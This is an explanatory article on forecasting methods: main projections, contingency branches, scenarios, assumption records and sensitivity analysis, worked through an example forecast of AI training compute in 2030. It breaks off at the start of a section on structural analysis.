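# Contingency and scenario methods in long-range technology forecasting

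## What a main projection with contingency branches is

Long-range technology forecasting is the attempt to predict, years in advance, how far a technology will advance. A common format combines one main projection with a few contingency branches, each showing what follows if a named condition differs from what the main projection assumes. Energy agencies often work this way. In a 2014 outlook, the US Energy Information Administration projected a 2040 oil price of $141 a barrel in its reference case and prices from $75 to $204 in other cases (Paltsev, 2016, *Energy Scenarios*).

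The same layout suits a question about AI, such as how much effective compute the largest training run will use in 2030 compared with 2026, and how the forecast would change if the supply of AI chips slows.

### The AI terms

An AI model starts out as a large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them against examples until the model performs well. **Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that over 100 experts helped prepare.

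Data means the material a model learns from, including text, images, and synthetic data, which AI models generate. More data takes more operations to process, so data and training compute tend to rise together. A developer who runs short of good data gets less out of extra chips.

**Algorithmic efficiency** is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Better training methods raise it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which scores higher on a range of tests.

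**Effective compute** puts the two together. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, here 2026:

effective compute in 2030 = training compute in 2030 × (efficiency in 2030 ÷ efficiency in 2026)

For example, a run with ten times the operations of the 2026 run, using methods that need a third as many operations for the same result, has thirty times its effective compute. The product has no separate term for data, so forecasters have to represent a data shortage as a smaller run or a smaller efficiency gain. If they forget this, they can assume unlimited data without noticing.

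Effective compute measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. One measure of capability is the **time horizon** used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. It is unrelated to the **forecast horizon**, the time between making a forecast and the date it describes.

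### The parts of the forecast

The forecast quantity in the example is the effective compute of the largest run in 2030 divided by that of the largest run in 2026. The forecast horizon is four years.

A **driver** is a quantity or condition whose course strongly affects the forecast quantity, such as chip supply, investment, data or algorithmic progress. An assumption is what the forecaster supposes about a driver or about the background, for example that chip output keeps growing at its recent rate or that no war cuts off shipments. Chip supply deserves attention in a four-year forecast because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a chip plant typically takes three to five years to build, so a plant begun in 2026 may or may not be producing in time for a run in 2030.

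The **response rule** is the stated relation that turns driver values into a value for the forecast quantity. Here it can be multiplication. Training compute is the number of chips in the run, times the operations each chip actually performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain gives effective compute. The **main projection** is the result of applying the rule to the central assumptions, and a **contingency branch** is the result when the forecaster changes the assumption about a named driver.

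A **side case** is a branch that changes one driver and leaves the other inputs as they were. For example, if the chip stock in 2030 is half what the main projection has and nothing else changes, the largest run gets half the chips, and the rule gives half the effective compute. Side cases are easy to compute, but they are also easy to misread because buyers react to shortages. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips, and they expect the major companies to be able to sustain growth for a while by capturing large fractions of the stock. If the leading developer's share rose from 10% to 20% while the stock was half as large as projected, its run would be the same size as in the main projection, whereas the side case would show it halved.

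A **scenario** is an internally consistent account of a possible future, with or without numbers or a probability, so it has to deal with that reaction. A scenario about scarce chips, for example, must include who gets them. Some branches are scenarios, but many are only side cases. Both kinds of branch can have a **signpost**, an observable result, chosen in advance, that shows which branch events are following. One example is chip shipments below a set level by a set date.

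### One sentence, four readings

People who write about the future use words like "prediction", "projection" and "scenario" loosely. Paltsev cites MacCracken's distinction between a prediction, which concerns what will happen, and a projection, which concerns what could happen under some conditions. He then says he will treat "outlook" and "forecast" as synonyms of "scenario". This looseness is a practical problem because a sentence such as "In 2030 the largest training run uses 3,000 times as much compute as today's" can carry quite different commitments.

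| Read as | The speaker's claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | This will happen, or is the likeliest outcome | A clearly different figure in 2030 |
| Projection | The figure follows from stated assumptions | A slip in the derivation; assumptions unfit for the use |
| Conditional forecast | This will happen if a stated condition holds | The condition holds and the figure is different |
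| Scenario | The world could hang together this way | An inner contradiction |

Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues project that five more years at that rate would multiply it by 3,125. The calculation doesn't show whether the rate will last. Elsewhere they make a conditional forecast that, if investment is sustained, chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from scaling at current rates until 2030. This forecast could fail if investment continued but too few chips were produced to sustain those rates.

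Readers tend to overlook the condition attached to a projection. The oceanographer Roger Revelle gave an example at a meeting whose discussions appeared in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). In 1935 a US planning commission projected that the country's population would be 165 million by 1990, but it had already reached 190 million by 1965. The man who organised the work had pointed out that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued. Revelle said that everybody used the number and ignored this condition.

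A main projection is a projection in the sense of the table. It is also a forecast if its maker thinks its assumptions are the most likely ones, which varies in practice. Paltsev found that some energy bodies offered a "most likely" path, while others offered a reference case and explicitly warned that it need not be likely or desirable. The International Energy Agency's central scenario followed from policies already in place or planned, so it partly reflected what governments had so far agreed to do, but a government might well read it as the agency's best guess.

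### What the branches are for

In an essay in *Toward the Year 2000*, Fred Iklé complained that people judge all predictions as if they had one purpose. Branched forecasts have at least three purposes, and a branch that is good for one may be poor for another. A power company that expects to supply a large AI data centre in 2030 could use a branched forecast for any of them.

It may want to know what is likely. Then the main projection should sit near the middle of what the forecaster expects, and the branches should between them cover most of the remaining possibilities without overlapping. A remote possibility has little claim to a place. (Whether the branches should also carry numerical probabilities is a matter of dispute.)

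Or the company may already have a plan, say for a new substation, and want to test it. A branch then matters for the damage it could do to the plan, so an unlikely branch may be the most useful of the set. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, describes a pure case of this in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). By 1973 his team was sure that a disruption of oil supply was coming, but it still wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, the typical times needed to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay it off. The planners considered both scenarios illusions, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a disruption that failed to come. For the power company, the equivalent is a branch in which chips arrive late and the substation stands idle.

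The remaining purpose is to widen what planners consider. Herman Kahn, discussed next, put stretching the imagination first in a list of objectives reproduced in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016). Branches for this purpose have to depart from what the planners already believe and describe the mechanism well enough for someone to act on it. The power company might consider a future in which developers stop paying for ever larger training runs and use their chips to run existing models instead. The size of the largest run would then no longer be a good guide to electricity demand. Novelty alone does little to change decisions. After Wack and his colleagues presented their 1972 scenarios at Shell, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres really acted on them.

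### Kahn and Wiener's standard world

Kahn was a nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. In 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a Commission on the Year 2000, which asked Kahn for "baselines" from which to discuss policy. He and Anthony Wiener supplied them in the book *The Year 2000* (1967) and in a shorter article of the same year, *The Next Thirty-Three Years*.

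They began with long-term trends that seemed likely to continue, such as economic growth, urbanisation and the accumulation of scientific knowledge, and then projected measurable quantities consistent with those trends. The result was a "surprise-free" projection, defined as "one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility". Their projection of world population in 2000 took in whatever evidence and theory bore on current expectations and gave 6.4 billion, whereas a naive extension of the current trend, they wrote, would give about 7.2 billion.

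Next they combined the most likely predictions into a coherent future, the Standard World, which they called "least improbable." They arranged eight "canonical variations" around it in three groups: two worlds more integrated than the standard one, three more inward-looking, and three in greater disarray.

"Least improbable" is a modest phrase, and they meant it modestly. In a passage of the book that Muehlhauser quotes, they imagine a thousand things that could happen. The surprise-free projection may have a probability well below one in a hundred and still be likelier than any of the other 999. They also thought it would be very surprising if thirty-three years passed without many surprises. So why single out a centre at all? Their answer was that over a long period the curve of probabilities often looks flat, and an analyst who waits for one future to stand out will never start. An almost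 arbitrary choice at least gives readers something definite to disagree with. (The book's separate list of a hundred technical innovations was a bolder affair, and a later panel judged about 45% of it accurate.)

The Standard World is recognisably a main projection. The variations are looser than contingency branches, because each follows a political theme, such as a dynamic Europe or Japan, whereas a branch starts from a stated change in a driver. They also cover a narrow range. Kahn and Wiener assumed much the same growth for the ten major powers in all of them, and even the worlds in disarray contain no large central war. The surprise-free projection excluded depression, revolution and invasion by definition, though such events had been common since 1900. Anyone who took the eight variations for the full range of futures would have been badly misled, though Kahn and Wiener did say what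 they had left out.

### Several scenarios and no centre

Wack knew Kahn's approach and first tried it at Shell's French company. Practitioners who build on his work usually present several scenarios and don't call any of them central. According to a retrospective in Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell-style scenario planning was never really about predicting the future.

Wack argued against relying on a single forecast. He accepted that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, but thought this made them dangerous, because they mostly assume that tomorrow will resemble today and so fail at the big shifts, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack did not think better forecasters would solve this problem.

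According to a summary of Wack's views in *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), managers given three scenarios along one dimension take the middle one as the most likely, and those given an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario settle on the midpoint between them. Wack therefore wanted scenarios to describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world". A later article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, recommends plausible futures over probable ones on the ground that nobody can assign precise probabilities in turbulent conditions.

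These objections are serious against a main projection that stands alone, but weaker against one with branches. A branch such as "chip supply slows" means little without a main projection of how fast supply would otherwise grow, and a company ordering transformers needs a quantity to order. Wack's observation about managers is also a reason to include a central projection. If managers who aren't given one invent their own, a forecaster who omits it leaves the choice to someone who probably knows less.

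Shell did not treat its scenarios as equally as their reputation suggests. Wack included a surprise-free scenario in the first set because, he wrote, managers need to recognise their own outlook somewhere in the package, even though such a scenario rarely comes to pass. In 1972 the planners thought a supply disruption was the most likely outcome, and they wrote the alternatives largely to show how much would have to go right to avoid it. One alternative required three very unlikely things to happen at once. A year later they had made the disruption their surprise-free scenario, without claiming to know when it would happen or how far prices would rise. It served as a main projection, though it consisted more of an explanation than of numbers.

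One recent set of AI scenarios has no main projection. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, drew up four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and Bengio and colleagues present all four as plausible. The scenarios differ in detail about what AI systems can do, but they are ordered by a single variable, the speed of progress, which is the arrangement Wack distrusted. Four scenarios have no single middle one, so a reader may settle somewhere between "slows" and "continues". The set is still useful to a government that wants to know whether its policies would work at very different rates of progress, but it gives no ratio of effective compute for 2030 and no way to work out how much a slowdown in chips would reduce that ratio.

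## Making the main projection and writing down its assumptions

To get such a ratio, a forecaster first chooses a measurable quantity and a date, then selects a record of past values, fits a trend to it, decides in what sense the result is "main", and writes down the assumptions behind it. Forecasters who start with the record tend to forecast whatever quantity was recorded.

### The quantity and the date

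"The effective compute of the largest run in 2030" is still too vague to check. The forecaster must say whether a run belongs to the year it starts or the year it ends, since runs can last for months, and whose estimates of its size will be used, since many developers keep their training compute private. The example counts a run in the year it ends and uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a developer has finished a much larger run in 2026 without disclosing it, the true ratio for 2030 will be lower than an estimate based on public figures.

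The unit should also mean the same thing at both dates. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that a kilowatt-hour is a good unit for comparing costs over time, while a television set is a poor one because sets have improved so much. A FLOP also keeps its meaning over time. Algorithmic efficiency is less stable, because the size of the gain depends on which benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and which level of performance someone picks. The forecaster should name both in advance, for example by defining the measure as the training compute needed to match the best 2026 scores on a fixed list of benchmarks.

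### The reference record

The growth rate depends heavily on which past models the forecaster includes. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted trends to several selections of models from one database. The last column below shows each rate projected forward four years.

| Models counted | Growth in training compute | Over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× a year | 280× |
| Ten largest at any time, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× a year | 790× |
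| Ten largest, since 2018, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2× a year | 310× |
| Ten largest, since 2018, with them | 3.3× a year | 120× |
| Notable language models, June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× a year | 8,100× |
| Ten largest language models, since mid-2020 | 5.0× a year | 625× |

The AlphaGo systems played the board game Go and used most of their training compute to simulate games. Epoch AI had good reason to leave them out, but doing so changes the four-year result by a factor of more than two. The 9.5× rate mixes a one-off catch-up with growth that might last, because language models started out small and caught up with the largest AI models around 2020. The last row is the best match for the largest run in 2030, but even its 90% interval ran from 3.1× to 7.3× a year.

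Epoch AI tested its overall growth estimate of 4× to 5× a year by projecting forward from GPT-3, released in May 2020. The projection gave 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵, but the data behind the growth rate included GPT-4, so the match is weaker evidence than a true forecast would be. Epoch AI also calculated the rate using only models from before GPT-3 and got 3.2× or 6.9× a year, depending on the selection. Those rates put the March 2023 figure between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the range spans almost a factor of nine after less than three years.

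### Fitting the trend

An **exponential trend** multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year, so its logarithm follows a straight line. The running example assumes that training compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3× a year. These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Together they make effective compute grow 12× a year, and the main projection for 2030 is

12⁴ = 4⁴ × 3⁴ = 256 × 81 = 20,736 times the 2026 level.

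There are two common ways to fit such a trend to real data. One is to draw the best straight line through all the logarithms and extend it. The other, which Farmer and Lafond prefer, is a random walk with drift. It projects the average yearly change over the record forward from the latest observation. Suppose the largest run of 2026 is half the size that the fitted line implies. Extending the line assumes that developers will make up the whole shortfall by 2030, while the random walk carries the shortfall forward and gives half as much for 2030. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

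An **experience curve** relates cost to cumulative production instead of time. In the usual form, which goes back to a 1936 paper by Wright, every doubling of all the units ever made cuts the unit cost by the same percentage:

cost = a × (cumulative production)⁻ᵇ

With b = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. If cumulative production doubles every year, cost also falls by about 20% a year, and the experience curve is indistinguishable from a time trend. When *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both methods on past data, experience curves forecast only slightly better than time trends, and the two usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

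Time trends and experience curves give different forecasts when production changes pace, as many contingency branches suppose. If chip output slows, a time trend still projects the same fall in chip costs, whereas an experience curve projects a slower one. A forecaster can therefore use a time trend for the main projection without losing much accuracy, but should consider an experience curve for any branch about production.

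### How fast the error grows

Farmer and Lafond worked out how wrong a random-walk projection is likely to be. Let K be the typical size of a year's random departure from the trend, measured as a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. Let m be the number of yearly changes in the record and τ the forecast horizon in years. The variance of the forecast error is then

K² (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks. Each year brings a new one with variance K², and the variances add up over τ years. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated growth rate. That estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ².

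With ten past changes, the variance is 7.5K² at five years and 60K² at twenty. That is eight times the variance, so the typical error is about 2.8 times as large. New shocks account for two-thirds of the variance at five years, but by twenty years two-thirds comes from error in the estimated growth rate. The two contributions are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, and beyond that the growth-rate error contributes more.

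The formula treats K as known. A forecaster who has to estimate K from the same record should multiply the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which adds 29% when m is 10. Farmer and Lafond then tested the method on 53 technologies, using only the data available at past dates to forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. They made over 6,000 forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. When they added that correlation to the model, it matched the errors well.

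The test probably makes the method look a little more accurate than it is, because they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop. They also found that longer records gave smaller errors, up to the 16 yearly changes they tried. Long records are harder to use for AI, since Epoch AI found that growth among the largest models slowed around 2018. But for a four-year forecast, using six yearly changes instead of ten only raises the variance from 5.6K² to 6.7K².

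If K were 0.5 in the example (another invented number), effective compute would grow between 7× and 20× a year in about two years out of three. The range with a two-thirds chance of containing the 2030 value would be about 6,400 to 68,000. Doubling the variance, as the test suggests, would widen it to roughly 3,900 to 110,000.

### What "main" means

With the same invented K, and before doubling the variance, the forecast for the 2030 ratio has a median of 20,736, so the result is as likely to be above that value as below it. The same forecast has a mean of about 41,800, because a few very high outcomes pull the average up, and its most likely value is only about 5,100. The most likely value also depends on the scale, and on a logarithmic axis it is 20,736. The median is the same on both scales, which is a good reason to prefer it for a quantity that grows exponentially.

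The gap between the most likely date and the median date has caused public confusion. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story, which they called their best guess, of AI reaching and passing human level in 2027. Many readers thought the group expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by that year. In November 2025 the group added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later, which anyone grading the scenario also needs to know.

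To see how both can be true, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 45% split between later years and never. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2030. A policy adviser who reads "2027" as the median will think the forecaster sees a 50% chance of AGI by the end of that year, when the forecaster's estimate is 23%.

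A forecast written as a story tends to run ahead of the median if the writer picks the most likely continuation at every step. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs one period at a time, each following from the last. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening on schedule if the earlier ones did, the most likely single path has every step on time. That path has only a 35% chance of happening, because there are ten chances for a delay, even though a delay at any particular step is unlikely.

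A third way to make the main projection is to hold current policies fixed, much as the International Energy Agency does in its central scenario. For AI, this could mean assuming that chip export rules stay as they were in 2026. This approach suits a government that wants to see what a new policy would change, because it can compare the new policy with the old one. It is weak for forecasting AI, though, because the policies may well change within four years.

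The median is the best default for a number that someone will use to order equipment or compare with the outcome. A most likely path works better as a narrative, provided that the forecaster labels it as such beside the headline date. The example treats 20,736 as a median, which assumes that 4× and 3× are the medians of the two growth rates and that errors in their logarithms are symmetrical around the centre. Without a condition like this, multiplying two medians may not give the median of the product.

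### The example beside published estimates

The example's growth rate for training compute, 4× a year, is lower than the latest figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, gives 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Bengio and colleagues also use 5×. At that rate, training compute would grow 625× in four years rather than 256×.

Algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. Bengio and colleagues report a range of roughly 2× to 6× a year from a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3× from the falling price of running AI models. It uses openly available models to limit the effect of changes in competition, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. This supports the example's 3× only indirectly, because it concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

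Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked at training directly. They placed 179 models on one capability scale using scores from 38 benchmarks. To estimate how much capability extra compute adds, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the training recipe stays the same within each generation. They attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate of the gain from better methods was 6× a year, but it depends heavily on which Llama generation is used. Llama 2 alone gives 4×, Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. Compounded over four years, that range runs from no gain to a gain of more than six million times.

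*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate still. It tracks the smallest amount of compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability. This is a reasonable way to estimate how soon small developers can match today's best models, but a poor guide to the largest training run. A small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, which is why Ho and colleagues left out models trained this way. The developer of the largest model usually has no larger model to learn from.

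In early 2026, Epoch AI argued that most of the apparent gain in algorithms in these studies might come from better data. If so, the 3× in the example is partly an assumption that the data will keep improving.

If compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, the combined growth is 15× a year, or about 51,000× over four years. With 6× for efficiency, the four-year figure is 810,000×. The example's 20,736× is therefore on the low side and unsuitable as a forecast. Its annual rate of 12× is close to one published figure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25× a year, which it rounds down to 10× to be conservative. However, that figure covers the total supply of effective compute, and the largest run can grow faster or slower than the total.

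### Finding the assumptions that matter

A projection like this rests on dozens of assumptions, most of them harmless. The US Army had a similar problem with its plans for up to thirty years ahead. It had been planning from trends, which lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method that RAND, an American research organisation, developed in response. Planners start from an existing plan and look for assumptions that are both important and vulnerable.

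An assumption is important if its failure would force planners to change the plan significantly. One Army plan assumed that American forces would fight alongside those of other countries. Having allies mattered a great deal to the Army, but the plan would have stayed the same without them, so this assumption did not count as important. The plan also assumed that American long-range weapons would work well in battle. That assumption was important, because the plan would have been in serious trouble if the weapons had performed badly. In a later book on the method, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing", which is a clearer term.

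An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the planning horizon. The horizon is essential because every assumption is vulnerable given unlimited time.

A forecast has no operations to change, so the test for load-bearing assumptions has to be numerical. In the example, a sensible threshold is whether an assumption's failure would change the 2030 ratio by at least a factor of two. Several assumptions behind the 4× rate meet that threshold.

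The main projection assumes that if training runs stop getting longer, developers will add enough chips to keep training compute growing as projected. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that on current trends developers will reach this limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer after 2027 and nothing else changes, training compute will grow 93× by 2030 instead of 256×.

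Another assumption is that someone will keep paying for larger runs. Chip performance per dollar is rising 1.49× a year, according to Epoch AI's trends page, so a run that uses 4× the compute a year later costs about 2.7× as much. By 2030 the largest run would cost around 52 times what it did in 2026. This assumption is vulnerable. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and had reached an annualized rate of almost $40 billion. Four more years at that growth rate would take it to about $10 trillion a year, while Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI by all companies at close to $1 trillion. Anthropic's growth rate will almost certainly fall before then. The largest run could still keep growing for a while if developers gave it a bigger share of their chips.

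Leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the world's chip supply only while their share of that supply is rising. Once that share is large, Epoch AI expects their growth in computing power to depend more on total chip production. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5× a year. If growth in the largest run's training compute slowed to that rate for the last two years of the forecast, training compute would grow 100× by 2030.

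The projection also depends heavily on the 3× figure for efficiency, and sources disagree about how steady those gains are. Genewein and colleagues describe past gains as mostly the sum of many small changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gain it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to a single design change, the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. It also finds that gains depend on how much compute a developer uses. If large jumps account for most of the progress, a smooth average is a poor guide to a four-year window, because the window may or may not contain a jump.

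The hardest assumptions to find are those nobody has stated. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised when the RAND team pointed this out, and the market declined before the company had fully considered that possibility. In the AI example, a similar search reveals the assumption that no law limits the size of training runs.

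### The assumption record

The forecaster can now write the assumptions down in a form that someone else can check. A short record for the example might look like this:

| Assumption | Value | Source | Range | It has failed if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest run | 4× a year | Round number; Epoch AI has 5× | 3× to 6× | The 2028 run uses under 9 or over 36 times the FLOP of the 2026 run |
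| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× a year | Round number; close to *The Price of Progress* | 2× to 6× | Matching the best 2026 scores in 2028 takes over 1/4 or under 1/36 of the compute |
| Cost of the largest run | 2.7× a year | 4 ÷ 1.49, using Epoch AI's chip figure | 2× to 4× | The 2028 run costs under 4 or over 16 times the 2026 run |
| Length of runs | Developers add chips when runs stop getting longer | Judgement | Failure could cut the result 2.7-fold | Runs stay the same length for a year and compute grows under 3× |
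| Data | Supply does not limit the largest run | Judgement | No figure | A leading developer shrinks a planned run for lack of data |
| Law | No government limits the size of runs | Judgement | Yes or no | A limit below the projected size takes effect where a leading developer trains |

The range for training compute is deliberately wider than Epoch AI's 4× to 6×, because that interval covers uncertainty about past growth but doesn't allow for a change of pace. The tests use 2028 because half the horizon would still be left, although a good signpost should give warning earlier. "Judgement" is an acceptable source as long as it is recorded as such, since readers will then know which assumptions to challenge.

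Dewar suggests showing the list to outsiders with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." He writes that some of the most critical hidden assumptions are discovered when a newcomer adds something that seemed too obvious to list.

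## Choosing the few drivers that get their own branches

The assumption record in the example has six rows, and a fuller one could have forty. A forecaster can't write a branch for each. Even with just a low and a high setting per driver, five drivers allow 32 combinations and ten allow 1,024. In practice, forecasters give branches to two to five drivers and keep everything else at its central value.

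### Cutting the list

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten uncertainties behind the OECD's four scenarios. Six concern what AI systems will be able to do: whether larger training runs keep improving performance, how well gains from training models to reason carry over to new problems, and progress in memory, physical skills, independent action and creativity. The other four are compute and data, algorithmic efficiency, the use of AI to develop AI, and social and economic conditions.

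The forecaster can drop most of this list because most items have little effect on the quantity being forecast. Robot skills, for example, would matter a great deal in a forecast of factory jobs, but they hardly affect the effective compute of the largest training run in 2030. The forecaster can also merge some items. AI that helps to develop AI would raise effective compute mainly by speeding up algorithmic progress, so it can count as a reason to expect high algorithmic efficiency.

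Forecasters usually then rank the remaining influences by impact and uncertainty. Impact is how much the forecast quantity would change if the influence took a different course, and uncertainty is how widely that course could vary. An influence gets its own branch only if both are high, much as Dewar singles out assumptions that are both important and vulnerable.

Chip performance per dollar has a large impact, since growth of 1.49× a year multiplies what a fixed budget buys by almost five over four years. But if its plausible range were only 1.4× to 1.6× a year (an invented range), the 2030 ratio would vary by a factor of 1.7, which is below the example's threshold of two. A strong but predictable influence like this belongs in the main projection, because a separate branch for it would differ little. Which company will do the largest run is hard to predict but makes little difference to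 the run's size, so the forecaster can ignore it.

The ranking suits a forecast of what is likely. Someone testing a plan should also keep unlikely but damaging events, such as a war that stops chip shipments.

### Changing one input at a time

A one-at-a-time sensitivity test quantifies the ranking. The forecaster sets each input in turn to its low and then its high value, keeping the others at their central values. With the ranges from the assumption record, the 2030 ratio changes as follows.

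| Input changed | Low result | High result | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 3× to 6× a year | 6,561 | 104,976 | 16 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 2× to 6× a year | 4,096 | 331,776 | 81 |
| Length of runs, which may stop growing after 2027 | about 7,600 | 20,736 | 2.7 |

Algorithmic efficiency ranks well ahead. The length of training runs also passes the threshold, but it helps determine training compute, so a forecaster who gave each its own branch would count the same slowdown twice.

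The test works well here because the response rule simply multiplies the drivers together. Raising compute growth from 4× to 6× a year multiplies the result by about five whatever happens to efficiency. Other rules are less convenient. For example, a training run needs chips and electricity to run them, so the scarcer of the two determines its size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chips and electricity available in 2030 would each allow a run 256 times the size of the 2026 run.

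| | Power allows 256× | Power allows 512× |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips allow 256×** | 256× | 256× |
| **Chips allow 512×** | 256× | 512× |

Doubling only the chips or only the power doesn't change the size of the run, but doubling both doubles it. A forecaster who tested these increases one at a time would conclude that neither matters and drop both.

**Variance-based sensitivity analysis** varies all the inputs together. The forecaster draws a value for each input from its range, applies the response rule, and repeats this thousands of times. The variance of the results measures the overall uncertainty. The forecaster then calculates two shares of that variance for each input. The first is the share that would disappear, on average, if the input's true value were known. The second is the share that would remain, on average, if all the other inputs were known. The second share is larger when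 the input matters partly through its combination with others.

In the chips and power example, suppose each limit is equally likely to be 256× or 512×, independently of the other. On average, learning the chip limit removes a third of the variance, while learning only the power limit leaves two-thirds of it, all due to chips. Chips therefore matter a good deal, and half of their effect depends on power. An input can safely stay at its central value if almost none of the variance would remain once every other input was known.

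The two growth rates in the earlier table have no such combined effect on a logarithmic scale. If the rates vary independently and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on that scale, efficiency accounts for about 72% of the variance and training compute for 28%.

### A published sensitivity test

A driver can matter greatly for one result and very little for another. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses assumptions about AI to calculate GDP, wages and unemployment in the United States in 2030. They ran scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change. All three used the same elasticity of capital supply, which is how strongly the supply of capital responds when its return rises. This number is influential but nobody has measured it, so they also reran the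 two larger scenarios with other values. They did the same for wage rigidity, which is how slowly pay in cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work) adjusts to demand.

Here are some of the results for the extreme scenario, as percentages above or below a path without AI.

| Setting | GDP | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +32.4 | +9.7 |
| Capital hard to add (elasticity 1) | +21.3 | −9.2 |
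| Capital easier to add (elasticity 6) | +37.2 | +18.3 |
| Cognitive wages fully flexible | +36.6 | +1.6 |
| Cognitive wages very rigid | +29.2 | +11.9 |

GDP rises substantially in every row, but the average wage rises or falls depending on capital supply. Changing the elasticity of capital supply from 1 to 6 changes the average wage by 27.5 percentage points, while moving from the substantial scenario to the extreme one at the baseline elasticity changes it by only 7.6 points. Wage forecasts that use this model should therefore give capital supply its own branch, even though the three headline scenarios don't vary it.

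Wage rigidity has a modest effect on GDP but determines whether AI hurts cognitive workers mainly through lower pay or through unemployment. With fully flexible wages, their pay ends up 42.2% below the path without AI and 2.6% of them are unemployed. With very rigid wages, their pay is 2.8% above that path but 24% of them are unemployed.

These runs change one setting at a time, but in a footnote Korinek and colleagues change several at once. They keep the substantial scenario's AI capability, adoption and productivity gains, but make capital hard to add, let AI automate more of the work it touches, make it harder for displaced workers to find new jobs, and remove the new tasks that would have employed some of them. GDP is still 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP without AI. In the ordinary substantial scenario, labour income is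 1.4% higher. They don't report the runs in between, so a reader can't tell how much of the loss comes from each change by itself and how much from combining them.

### Structural analysis

Sensitivity tests need a response rule, and many influences, such as export policy or public opinion, have no obvious place in one. In the 1970s, the French forecaster Michel Godet developed a method for such cases called **structural analysis**, or MICMAC after its French acronym. A group lists the factors and scores how strongly each one directly influences each of the others, usually from 0 (no influence) to 3 (strong influence).

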